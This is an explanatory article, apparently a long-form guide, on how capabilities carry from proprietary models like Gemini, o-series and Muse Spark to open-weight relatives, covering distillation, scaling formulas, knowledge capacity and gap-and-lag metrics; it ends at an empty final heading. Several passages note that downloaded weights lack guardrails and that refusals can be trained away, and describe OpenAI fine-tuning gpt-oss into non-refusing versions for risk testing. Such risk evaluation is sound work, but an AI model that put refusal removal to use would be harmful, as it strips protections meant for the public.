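# Open-weight models and their proprietary relatives: how far capability gains carry over

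## What makes an open-weight model a relative of a proprietary one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the parameters private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's products or a paid interface. Several companies make both kinds. Google sells access to Gemini and gives away Gemma. OpenAI sells access to its GPT and o-series models and in 2025 released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Meta sells access to Muse Spark and in October 2026 released Muse Spark Open.

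When a company's proprietary models improve, some of the improvement may reach its open-weight models. How much and how soon depends on how the two are related. They may be nearly identical, share only a name, or fall somewhere in between.

### Weights, training and the product around them

All of these models are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. A training algorithm sets them by running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

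The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey for governments, describes how developers build these models. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no training in following instructions or refusing them. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. According to the report, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Two models can therefore share a base, yet the older one may lack much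 of what makes the newer one better.

Customers usually use a system built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The system may also include guardrails, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitors that look for misuse, and controls that let the company close accounts. These guardrails are not part of the weights, but refusals the model learned in post-training are. Every copy of the weights therefore includes those refusals, though anyone who has a copy can try to train them away.

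"Open-weight" also means less than "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private. Outside researchers can examine the open model, but they don't have the proprietary weights to compare it with or the records of how the company made either model. This makes it hard to check how the two are related, and most of what is publicly known about the relationship comes from what the companies have chosen to state.

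### Degrees of kinship

An open-weight model is most closely related to a proprietary one when a company publishes the same weights it has been selling. Any test of the bare proprietary model then holds for the open one as well. Google, OpenAI and Meta have not done exactly this with the families compared here, but Meta came close. It began selling Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026 and published that version in October as Muse Spark Open, with one change. Meta's PyTorch team explains in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the open version went through a further round of safety training, meant to help it resist misuse when it runs without guardrails. Extra training alters the weights and can make a model somewhat less capable as well as more cautious. A score for Muse Spark 1.2 is therefore strong evidence of how Muse Spark Open would perform, but not a direct measurement.

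More distant relatives share a base model but differ in their post-training. Muse Spark Open also has a proprietary relative of this kind. According to the PyTorch team, it has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, the later version that Meta offers to developers on its *Muse Spark 1.3* page. Any advantage 1.3 has therefore comes from later training or from the system around it, and people who download Muse Spark Open do not get that advantage.

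A company can also train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, a method known as distillation. Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes a model of 30 billion parameters "distilled from Muse Spark" for use on consumer hardware. According to Meta's account, reported by the business news site Verdict, Muse Glimmer was trained on Muse Spark's outputs during pre-training, with a similar mix of data. Distillation can reproduce a large model's behaviour without copying its weights, but how much the small model can learn depends partly on its size. Muse Spark Open has about 27 times as many parameters as Muse Glimmer.

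The disclosed tie between gpt-oss and OpenAI's proprietary models is looser, based on similar training methods. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that OpenAI post-trained the two gpt-oss models by a process similar to the one for o4-mini, a small proprietary reasoning model, with supervised fine-tuning followed by a large amount of reinforcement learning. It adds that the training used techniques "informed by" OpenAI's most advanced internal models, including o3. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is an extended version of the one for o4-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI mentions no shared weights or teacher model, but "informed by" could refer to borrowed methods and does not rule out training on text that o3 had written. If the tie is only one of method, o4-mini's results are a reason to expect gpt-oss to do well, but not a firm one, since the same method can give better or worse results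 on a different base.

Gemma 4's relation to Gemini is harder to determine. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, describes the models only vaguely, as "built from the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3". The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) adds that Gemma 4 uses the Gemini tokenizer and that its pre-training resembles Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was pre-trained by distillation from a more capable teacher, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), an engineering paper that adapts open models to industrial use. Together these statements make it likely that Gemma 4 had a teacher too. A Gemini model is the obvious candidate, and a shared tokenizer would make distillation simpler. But the Gemma Team names no teacher. Google has disclosed shared tools and methods, and distillation from Gemini remains a reasonable guess.

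Similar architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) is poor evidence that one model descends from another. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls the design of Meta's small model "Gemma-like", although its teacher was Muse Spark. Companies publish the designs of their open models and competitors borrow them, so two models can have similar designs whether they come from the same firm or from rivals.

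Finally, the only published connection between two models may be their maker and brand, as with gpt-oss and GPT-5. OpenAI released them in the same week, and a buyer might assume that gpt-oss is a small version of GPT-5, then the company's most capable model. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss compares it with the o-series and GPT-4o and never mentions GPT-5. Its account of the training refers to "other frontier systems", which may or may not include GPT-5.

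The table gives the main pairs, with Muse Glimmer added because it is the clearest case of distillation.

| Proprietary relative | Open model | Release of weights | Total parameters | Link the company has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Gemma 4 | April 2026; a 12-billion size followed | Five models, the largest 31 billion | Common research and technology; Gemini tokenizer; no named teacher |
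| o4-mini and o3 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 117 billion and 21 billion | Post-training similar to o4-mini's; techniques informed by o3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | Version 1.2 plus safety post-training; same base as 1.3 |
| Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Distillation |

Total size can mislead because several of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. The number of active weights largely determines the computation per token, while the total determines how much memory the owner needs. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. Anyone may download Muse Spark Open, but rather few people can run it. At home, it runs on two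 Apple desktop machines with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, as Meta explains in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

The proprietary relative is not always the company's best model, so an open model can be very close to its relative and still some distance from the flagship. When Meta opened Muse Spark, it had just launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that it intends to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). OpenAI likened gpt-oss most closely to o4-mini, although it was also selling the larger o3.

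### What stays with the company

A downloaded model comes without the filters, monitors and account controls that surround a hosted one. Meta recommends that anyone who deploys Muse Glimmer build guardrails around it, but cannot enforce this. The extra safety training in Muse Spark Open is in effect an attempt to build into the weights some of the protection that a hosted product has outside them.

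Open-weight releases also leave out the tools that the company runs. Gpt-oss can use a web browser or run Python code if whoever runs it supplies the browser and a place to run the code. OpenAI recommends its hosted models for built-in tools, image and audio handling, and integration with its platform.

Some proprietary products also use far more computation on a hard question than a single run of the model. Meta launched the original Muse Spark with three reasoning modes, "instant", "thinking" and "contemplating", and stressed its work on multi-agent orchestration, in which several running copies of a model split up a task. DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama* noted at the time that Meta had not disclosed the model's size or architecture. Orchestration depends partly on the model and partly on the system around it. Meta trained Muse Spark Open to start and coordinate subagents, so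 that skill is in the weights, but the software that runs the agents and the data centre behind it are not. Outsiders can rebuild some of that system, and Meta has itself run Muse Spark Open on desktop machines inside Muse Code, its coding agent. A fair comparison between relatives still has to specify whether each score belongs to a bare model or to a model with its tools and helpers.

Finally, the file doesn't include later updates. A company that hosts a model can correct a fault for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them or guarantee that users will adopt a corrected version. Websites can take a model down, but copies on private machines remain.

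### Selling by kinship, and judging risk by it

Companies promote their open-weight models by linking them to their proprietary ones, as Google does with its line about Gemini 3. OpenAI credits the abilities of gpt-oss to the same techniques as its best proprietary reasoning models, and tells developers that they are getting the same safety standards. These statements may all be true, but they don't specify how closely the models are related, which a buyer would need to know to estimate how much of the proprietary model's performance to expect.

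These ties also affect judgments about danger, where mistakes are harder to undo. Meta tested Muse Glimmer directly for chemical and biological risk. For cyberattack and loss-of-control risk, it inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. This is a sensible argument about ability, provided that Muse Glimmer is weaker in those two domains and remains so after others fine-tune it. But in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the residual risk of Muse Spark as deployed within Meta AI, its own assistant, whereas Muse Glimmer runs on private computers. The earlier rating can carry over to a weaker student model only to the extent that it rested on what Muse Spark could do, rather than on the surrounding product.

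Meta reasoned similarly about Muse Spark Contemplating, a stronger version of Muse Spark that does more reasoning. Meta ran a targeted subset of the earlier tests and relied for the rest on "mitigations carried over from Muse Spark", according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. The inference is better supported here, at least for the guardrails, because both versions ran inside Meta AI.

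The two uses are in some tension, because an advertisement gains from making the open model sound close to the flagship, while a risk argument like the one for Muse Glimmer depends on the open model being much less capable than its proprietary relative. For its gpt-oss safety case, OpenAI tested the model directly rather than relying on its similarity to proprietary models. Before release, it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, producing versions that no longer refused, and measured what those versions could do.

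## How do gains pass from a proprietary model to an open one?

A company can copy the proprietary model's weights, train the open model on its outputs, or reuse the data and training tasks that improved it. Many releases combine these methods. Each method loses something different, which helps explain why an open model may match its proprietary relative at mathematics but fall far behind it on factual knowledge.

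### Copying the base model

The most direct way to pass on gains is to build the open model from the proprietary model's base, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open. The open model then keeps everything the network learned in pre-training, but it is as large as the original and needs as much memory and computation.

The open model stops gaining when the company trains a new base for its next product. Companies don't always announce such a change, but outsiders can look for signs of it. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models about obscure facts and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never did, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hardest questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share a base. By this test, each version from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 had a new or heavily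 changed base, and so did each new generation of Gemini's smaller Flash models. Some comparisons rest on only 11 shared errors, so the evidence about any single pair is weak. But if the general pattern is right, an open model built on one of these bases would miss the pre-training gains of the next version.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Companies often want their free model to be much smaller than the flagship. A large network's weights don't fit into a small one, so they use distillation, which trains the small model (the student) to imitate the large one (the teacher). When a language model reads text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary pre-training teaches a model to predict the token that did come next, while distillation teaches the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same text, but only the student's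 weights change.

The usual measure is the cross-entropy between the two lists, which the Gemma Team gives in *Gemma 2* (2024) as

$$L = -\sum_x P_T(x)\,\log P_S(x)$$

Here $P_T(x)$ is the teacher's probability for token $x$ and $P_S(x)$ is the student's. Even a perfect student has a loss above zero, because the teacher is itself uncertain. Subtracting that uncertainty (the teacher's entropy) leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is zero when the lists match:

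$$D_{KL}(P_T \parallel P_S) = \sum_x P_T(x)\,\log \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so training on either quantity has the same effect.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "To get home she took the".

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| train | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
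| soup | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With natural logarithms, the student's cross-entropy before training is −(0.6 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.5) = 1.275. Subtracting the teacher's entropy of 0.898 gives a KL divergence of 0.377. After some training, the cross-entropy falls to 0.938 and the KL divergence to 0.040.

Suppose the sentence in the training data ends with "train". Ordinary training pushes each word's score in proportion to the target minus the student's probability, which is +0.8 for "train", −0.3 for "bus" and −0.5 for "soup". This pushes "bus" down, even though it is the most likely ending. Distillation pushes "bus" up by 0.3 and "train" up by 0.1, and pushes "soup" down by 0.4. The student learns from one sentence that both "bus" and "train" make sense, which would take many sentences with ordinary training.

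The benefit also appears with full-sized vocabularies. The Gemma Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model trained with the teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, while the one trained from scratch averaged 60.3.

Full lists of probabilities take up a lot of space. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that storing them for 2 trillion tokens of text, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, would take some 260 petabytes. Google's Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000, and its developers sampled just 256 of the teacher's values at each position (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Such shortcuts can raise the student's loss. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, the loss rose by 0.11, though mixing in the real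 next token removed nearly all of the increase.

Training a student model on a teacher's token probabilities favours the company that owns the teacher. That company can see every probability, while paying customers usually get little more than the generated text. It can also give the teacher and student the same tokenizer, so that their probabilities cover the same tokens.

### When a better teacher stops helping

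If the flagship improves, a student that learns from it should improve as well. To find out by how much, Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs they held the teachers fixed and varied the students' size and training. In another they held the students fixed and varied the teachers. A third set paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. From 697 results they fitted a formula for the student's loss:

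$$L_S = L_T + G\,H$$

$$H = \big(A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}$$

$$G = L_T^{-c_0}\,\Big[1 + \big(L_T / (d_1 \tilde{L}_S)\big)^{1/f_1}\Big]^{-c_1 f_1}$$

Loss here means how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would have reached on that many tokens without a teacher. The other letters, except $G$ and $H$, are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. The teacher's size and training data don't appear because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

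The first term is the teacher's own loss, which a student of unlimited ability would match. The second, $G$ times $H$, is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, and at some point the two changes cancel out.

The published constants can be applied, for example, to a student model with 198 million parameters that trains on 128 billion tokens, with teachers that each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

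| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| No teacher | n/a | 2.48 |

The smallest teacher makes the student worse, and the middle one helps a little. The largest teacher is far better than the middle one, but its student is no better. The difference between 2.45 and 2.47 is within the formula's error of about 1%, so it isn't evidence that the largest teacher hurts. In some of the actual runs, however, students did get worse as their teachers improved, which researchers call the capacity gap.

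Busbridge and colleagues prove that a better teacher can produce a worse student in a setting much simpler than language models. Teacher and student each approximate a target by adding up basic functions, with a cap on the total weight each can use. As long as the teacher has fewer functions than the student, giving it more helps both. Beyond that point, the teacher puts part of its capped weight on functions the student doesn't have, which leaves less for the student to copy. In language models, too, the divergence between student and teacher widened as the teacher improved.

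A company can respond by choosing a teacher to suit the student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) found that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. The researchers tested models below 3 billion parameters, then extended the tests to 7 billion. Busbridge and colleagues treat this proportional relationship as a special case of their own result, one that holds when every teacher has been trained the ideal amount for its size.

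The evidence conflicts on whether longer training favors a larger or smaller teacher. In Google's test for Gemma 3, a small teacher was better in short runs and a large one in long runs. The formula gives the opposite result for the 198-million-parameter student. It predicts that the largest teacher in the table would beat the middle one at 4 billion tokens, 2.54 to 2.60, but lose that lead by 128 billion. Google does not give the sizes of its two teachers, so it's hard to explain the disagreement. I would not use the formula to predict how well a particular Gemma model learned from its teacher.

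Distillation also saves computation without raising the limit on what a small model can do. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training catches up given enough data. If a company had to build a teacher just to train one student, it would do better to train the student directly. Distillation makes more sense for a company with a flagship, which already has its teacher. Even so, a large jump in the flagship's ability may bring only a small one in a distilled model, unless the student is made larger too.

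### Training on text the teacher wrote

Distillation can also work through text alone. The teacher answers many prompts, the developers filter the answers, and the student trains on them like any other text. This requires neither the teacher's probabilities nor a shared tokenizer, but the student gets less information, since each answer shows one choice and not the alternatives. In the earlier example, the teacher would write "train" three times in ten, and the student would have to see many answers to learn the proportions. If the student sees only the teacher's top choice each time, it becomes overconfident, as Busbridge and colleagues found. The Gemma Team used answers written mostly by a larger teacher in the first stage of Gemma 2's post-training.

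Anyone with access to a chatbot can collect its answers and train another model on them, which set off an argument about whether outsiders could cheaply copy ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but automatic tests of knowledge and skill showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the raters had mostly noticed the style. Larger base models helped more than extra imitation data, so the paper recommended that open developers work on better base models.

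In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a student model can learn more than manner from a teacher's text. Many readers had concluded the opposite from the earlier result, which was sound for its time. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, most of which contained the full working as well as the answer. A student of 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition in which a better style can't produce correct answers. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to it.

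Several things had changed since 2023. The written-out steps gave the student a method to copy, not just a result. DeepSeek could check the final answers and throw out the wrong ones. The base models were also much stronger, which fits the 2023 advice. The 2023 experiments had already found that imitation works on a narrow task if the data covers it well, and DeepSeek extended that finding to step-by-step reasoning, which is useful almost everywhere. Nobody has shown that the same method gives a small model a large model's store of facts.

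The scaling formula may not apply to students that learn from a teacher's text. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for this method and mention the R1 students as one of its successes, but they did not test it.

### Letting the student write and the teacher score

When a student model trained only on its teacher's text generates its own, one mistake puts it in a situation that never came up in training, where it is more likely to make another. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it has generated itself. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), this limits the build-up of errors and shows more precisely which tokens helped or hurt the result.

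The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own probability for each token in it. For each token, the student receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to raise the total reward, and the updated student writes another answer. According to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student determines where the supervision applies and the teacher supplies the target.

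In the three-word example, a student that writes "soup" gets a reward of ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The reward is +0.69 for "bus" and +0.41 for "train". Weighted by how often the untrained student picks each word, the average reward is −0.516. The negative of this average is the reverse KL, the KL divergence with student and teacher swapped, so raising the average reward lowers the reverse KL. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that this procedure is equivalent to a standard form of reinforcement learning. The student gets a score at every token, rather than a reward only for a correct final answer.

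The direction of the divergence affects what a small student learns. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) explains that the ordinary (forward) KL makes the student cover every option to which the teacher gives some probability, while the reverse KL makes it concentrate on the teacher's main options. Compare the untrained student with one that gives 98% probability to "bus" and 1% to each of the other words. The forward KL favors the untrained student, whose divergence is lower (0.38 versus 0.96), while the reverse KL favors the "bus" student (0.42 versus 0.52).

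For pre-training, Busbridge and colleagues found the forward version clearly better, with a student loss of 2.42 against 2.70 for the reverse version. They measured how well the student predicts varied web text, where it helps to cover every option. A small model that answers questions needs only one good way to answer, which may be why recent on-policy methods tend to use the reverse version.

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* reports that the teacher's scores become less reliable further along the student's text. This is a drawback for long chains of reasoning, where the student has the most chances to make a mistake.

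A student can also have more than one teacher. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which a routing rule sends each question to a teacher specializing in its subject. An open model made this way might learn mathematics from one internal model and coding from another, so it would have no single proprietary relative for comparison.

### Reusing the filters, exercises and design

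Some gains carry over without training the open model on the proprietary model's outputs. When a company learns to pick better training data for its flagship, it can use the same filters for its open models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give an idea of how much this can help. They trained models on biographies of invented people, which let them count exactly how many facts each model had stored. When they mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that had seen each fact 100 times stored about 20 times less useful knowledge. Adding a marker to the useful text, like the name of a reliable website, cut the loss to a factor of two. Real web text doesn't divide as cleanly into useful and useless, so filtering it would probably help less.

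Developers can also reuse reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with an automatic way to check the result. For Gemma 3, Google rewarded the model for code that worked when run and for correct answers to mathematics problems. An environment built for a flagship can train a small model with little change, but the small model still has to find good answers by itself. A weak base model that almost never succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. A teacher model can help by showing it solutions that it would not have found.

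Architectural changes mostly reduce the computing resources needed to run a model. In tests for Gemma 3, Google restricted most layers to nearby text. This cut the extra memory needed for long inputs from 60% of the model's size to under 15%, with little effect on how well the model predicted text. Such savings can indirectly lead to better open models by letting a company fit a more capable model onto the same home computer.

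### Why reasoning fits into a small model better than facts

A model can use one method to solve any number of equations, but a museum's founding year is only useful for questions about that museum. The model can't work out the year from other facts it has learned, so it has to store the year. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The 2-bit limit held across the model sizes and designs they tested. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits, a common way to fit open models onto small machines, reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Other research that Bojie Li cites puts the limit closer to 3.6 bits per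 parameter, which would change the totals, but they would still depend on model size.

At 2 bits per parameter, Muse Glimmer could hold at most 60 billion bits and Muse Spark Open about 1.6 trillion. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, 14 billion bits would cover English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. But a model also needs its parameters for language and reasoning, and its training data repeats some facts far more often than others. A small model should therefore know most famous facts but miss many obscure ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found this pattern in models' recall of scholarly references. Recall depended on model size and on how often a topic appeared in the training data, and larger models gained mainly on the less-cited works. At the bottom of the range, models made up references that had the right form.

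Better training methods don't seem to overcome the limit. Bojie Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size on about 1,300 factual questions, from easy to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. If Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open followed that trend, the larger model would lead by about 23 points. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active at once, which makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts.

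He then looked at 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to see whether newer models scored higher on knowledge than older ones of the same size. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that relies heavily on reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they gained 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had published scores.

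Bojie Li's questions measure factual knowledge only roughly. Models that often decline to answer score lower, even if they could have answered correctly, and his estimate of a model's size from its score can be off by a factor of three. The companies that made the models reported the GPQA figures themselves, and some of the gain may come from training aimed at such tests. But these problems can't easily explain such a large difference between the two trends.

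Gemma shows the same split within one family. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 both come in a 27-billion-parameter size, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives scores for both. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 55.6 to 89.0, close to the 91.8 of the proprietary Gemini 2.0 Pro. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the score barely changed, from 9.2 to 10.0, while Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 44.3. The MATH problems are public and could have leaked into the training data, but the score also rose on another set, HiddenMath, from 14.8 to 60.3. Google changed much else between the two versions, so the gain in mathematics can't all be credited to distillation.

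More thinking time helps only a little with missing knowledge. In Bojie Li's tests, letting a model reason before it answered raised its score by 2.3 points on average, and not at all on the most obscure questions. A search tool helps more, because the model can look up what it never stored. A small model that reasons well and can search the web may therefore come much closer to its proprietary relative than its score on a closed-book test suggests.

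## How can the transfer be measured?

A small open model can nearly match its proprietary relative in mathematics and still be far behind it in factual knowledge, so no single number describes how much capability carries over. On any one test, the gap at release, the lag and the transfer ratio together give a fair picture.

### Gap, lag and ratio

The gap at release is the proprietary model's score minus the open model's score on the day the company publishes the weights. The lag is the time since a proprietary model first reached the open model's score. The transfer ratio is the open family's gain between two generations, divided by the proprietary family's gain over the same period. If $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the scores of two successive open models, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the best proprietary scores on their release days, then

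$$\text{gap at second release} = P_2 - O_2 \qquad\qquad \text{transfer ratio} = \frac{O_2 - O_1}{P_2 - P_1}$$

Suppose a company sells a model called Atlas and publishes the weights of a smaller one called Pebble. Both take a test of 100 questions.

| Model (invented) | Weights | Release | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 1 | Proprietary | January, year 1 | 50 |
| Pebble 1 | Open | April, year 1 | 45 |
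| Atlas 1.5 | Proprietary | July, year 1 | 60 |
| Atlas 2 | Proprietary | January, year 2 | 70 |
| Pebble 2 | Open | April, year 2 | 60 |

Pebble 2 scores 60 when it comes out, and the best Atlas model scores 70, so the gap is 10 points. An Atlas model first scored 60 the previous July, so the lag is nine months. Between the two Pebble releases, Pebble gained 15 points and Atlas gained 20, which makes the transfer ratio 15/20, or 0.75.

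The gap was 5 points a generation earlier. It doubled because Pebble gained three quarters as much as Atlas, which widened the gap by 20 × (1 − 0.75) = 5 points. Any ratio below 1 widens the gap when the proprietary family is improving, so an open family can improve quickly and still fall further behind.

A new proprietary model changes the gap but not the lag. If the company launched an Atlas 3 the next day with a score of 85, the gap would jump from 10 points to 25, but Pebble 2 would still be level with the Atlas of the previous July. The two measures also differ for real models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best proprietary model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the gap was 9 points.

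In a small family, the result on a single question can also change the lag a great deal. If Pebble 2 had scored 61, the first Atlas to reach that score would be Atlas 2, and the lag would be three months instead of nine. This is less of a problem in comparisons across the whole industry, because new proprietary models come out more often and the steps between them are shorter. The transfer ratio is unreliable when the proprietary family has barely improved. If both families gained 2 points, the ratio would be 1, but an error of one point in an Atlas score could make it 2.

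### When the ratio goes above 1

A ratio above 1 may result from a ceiling on the test, rather than from the open family gaining more capability than the proprietary family. Suppose that on an easier (also invented) test, Atlas goes from 90 to 96 while Pebble goes from 60 to 84. The ratio is 24/6, or 4, but Atlas could not have gained more than 10 points. Both cut their errors by 60%, Atlas from 10 wrong answers to 4 and Pebble from 40 to 16.

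Most popular benchmarks eventually stop separating the best models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual cycle: someone designs a benchmark to separate current models, developers improve their scores until the best models are all near the top, and people lose interest. A transfer ratio measured late in that cycle makes the open family look better than it is.

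The ratio can also exceed 1 when the open family gets a feature that the proprietary one already had. Suppose Atlas could read images from the start and rises from 60 to 70 on a test about charts. Pebble 1 can't read images and scores 10 by guessing, while Pebble 2 can and scores 50. The ratio is again 4, but most of Pebble's gain comes from an ability that Atlas had before the period began. If an older Atlas without image input also scored 10, measuring from that version raises Atlas's gain to 60 and lowers the ratio to 0.67. The ratio alone also doesn't show that Pebble 2 is still 20 points behind.

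The ratio measures how closely the two families' gains match. Even a reliable ratio doesn't prove that anything passed from one family to the other, because both could have improved by using the same published research. Establishing the cause requires evidence about how the company trained the models.

### Other reasons for a difference in scores

If Pebble 2 were twice as large as Pebble 1, it would probably score higher even if nothing had carried over from Atlas. Comparing models of equal size avoids this problem, but companies often change the sizes from one generation to the next. Size also affects which open model to compare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) sorts models by the hardware they need. The best model that runs on one server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

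Reasoning models do better when they can write more tokens before answering. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that rated hacking tasks by how long they take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a limit of 2 million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of 10 million. If a tester gave a proprietary model the higher limit and its open relative the lower one, much of the resulting gap would come from the token limits rather than the weights.

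Tools and surrounding software cause a similar problem. Mozilla notes that the index scores it cites for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for deployed systems that can fall back on another model. An open model's score is usually for one set of weights. Running every model in the same agent software makes the comparison fairer, but it may leave out tools that the proprietary product's customers would have.

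Test questions can also get into the training data, or developers can tune a model for well-known tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than proprietary ones on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. It suggests that open developers may be tuning harder for public benchmarks. If so, public scores make the gap look smaller than it is.

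Many published scores come from the companies that made the models. In Mozilla's comparison, the open model Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, and Sol scored 88.8. Mozilla labels these scores "mostly vendor-run", so the half-point difference means very little. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their tests themselves. They tested each open model with the software, hardware and settings current at its release, and they used fixed versions of the proprietary models.

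Scores from the same index may not be comparable from one month to another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the firm's separate Progress Index to compare models over several years.

Epoch AI's index has the same problem, though it is less obvious. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open and proprietary models at about 7 points, which it said was similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 table, o3 has 147.3 points and GPT-5 has 150.0, a gap of only 2.7. The models were the same, so the change presumably comes from new test results and a fresh estimate of the whole scale. A transfer ratio would be meaningless if it used an open family's first score from the old table and its second from the new one.

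Scoring every model on the latest version solves this but makes older models harder to rank. As yaroslavvb points out, models from 2023 all score near the bottom of today's hard tests, so their order there is partly noise.

### How far open models trail proprietary ones

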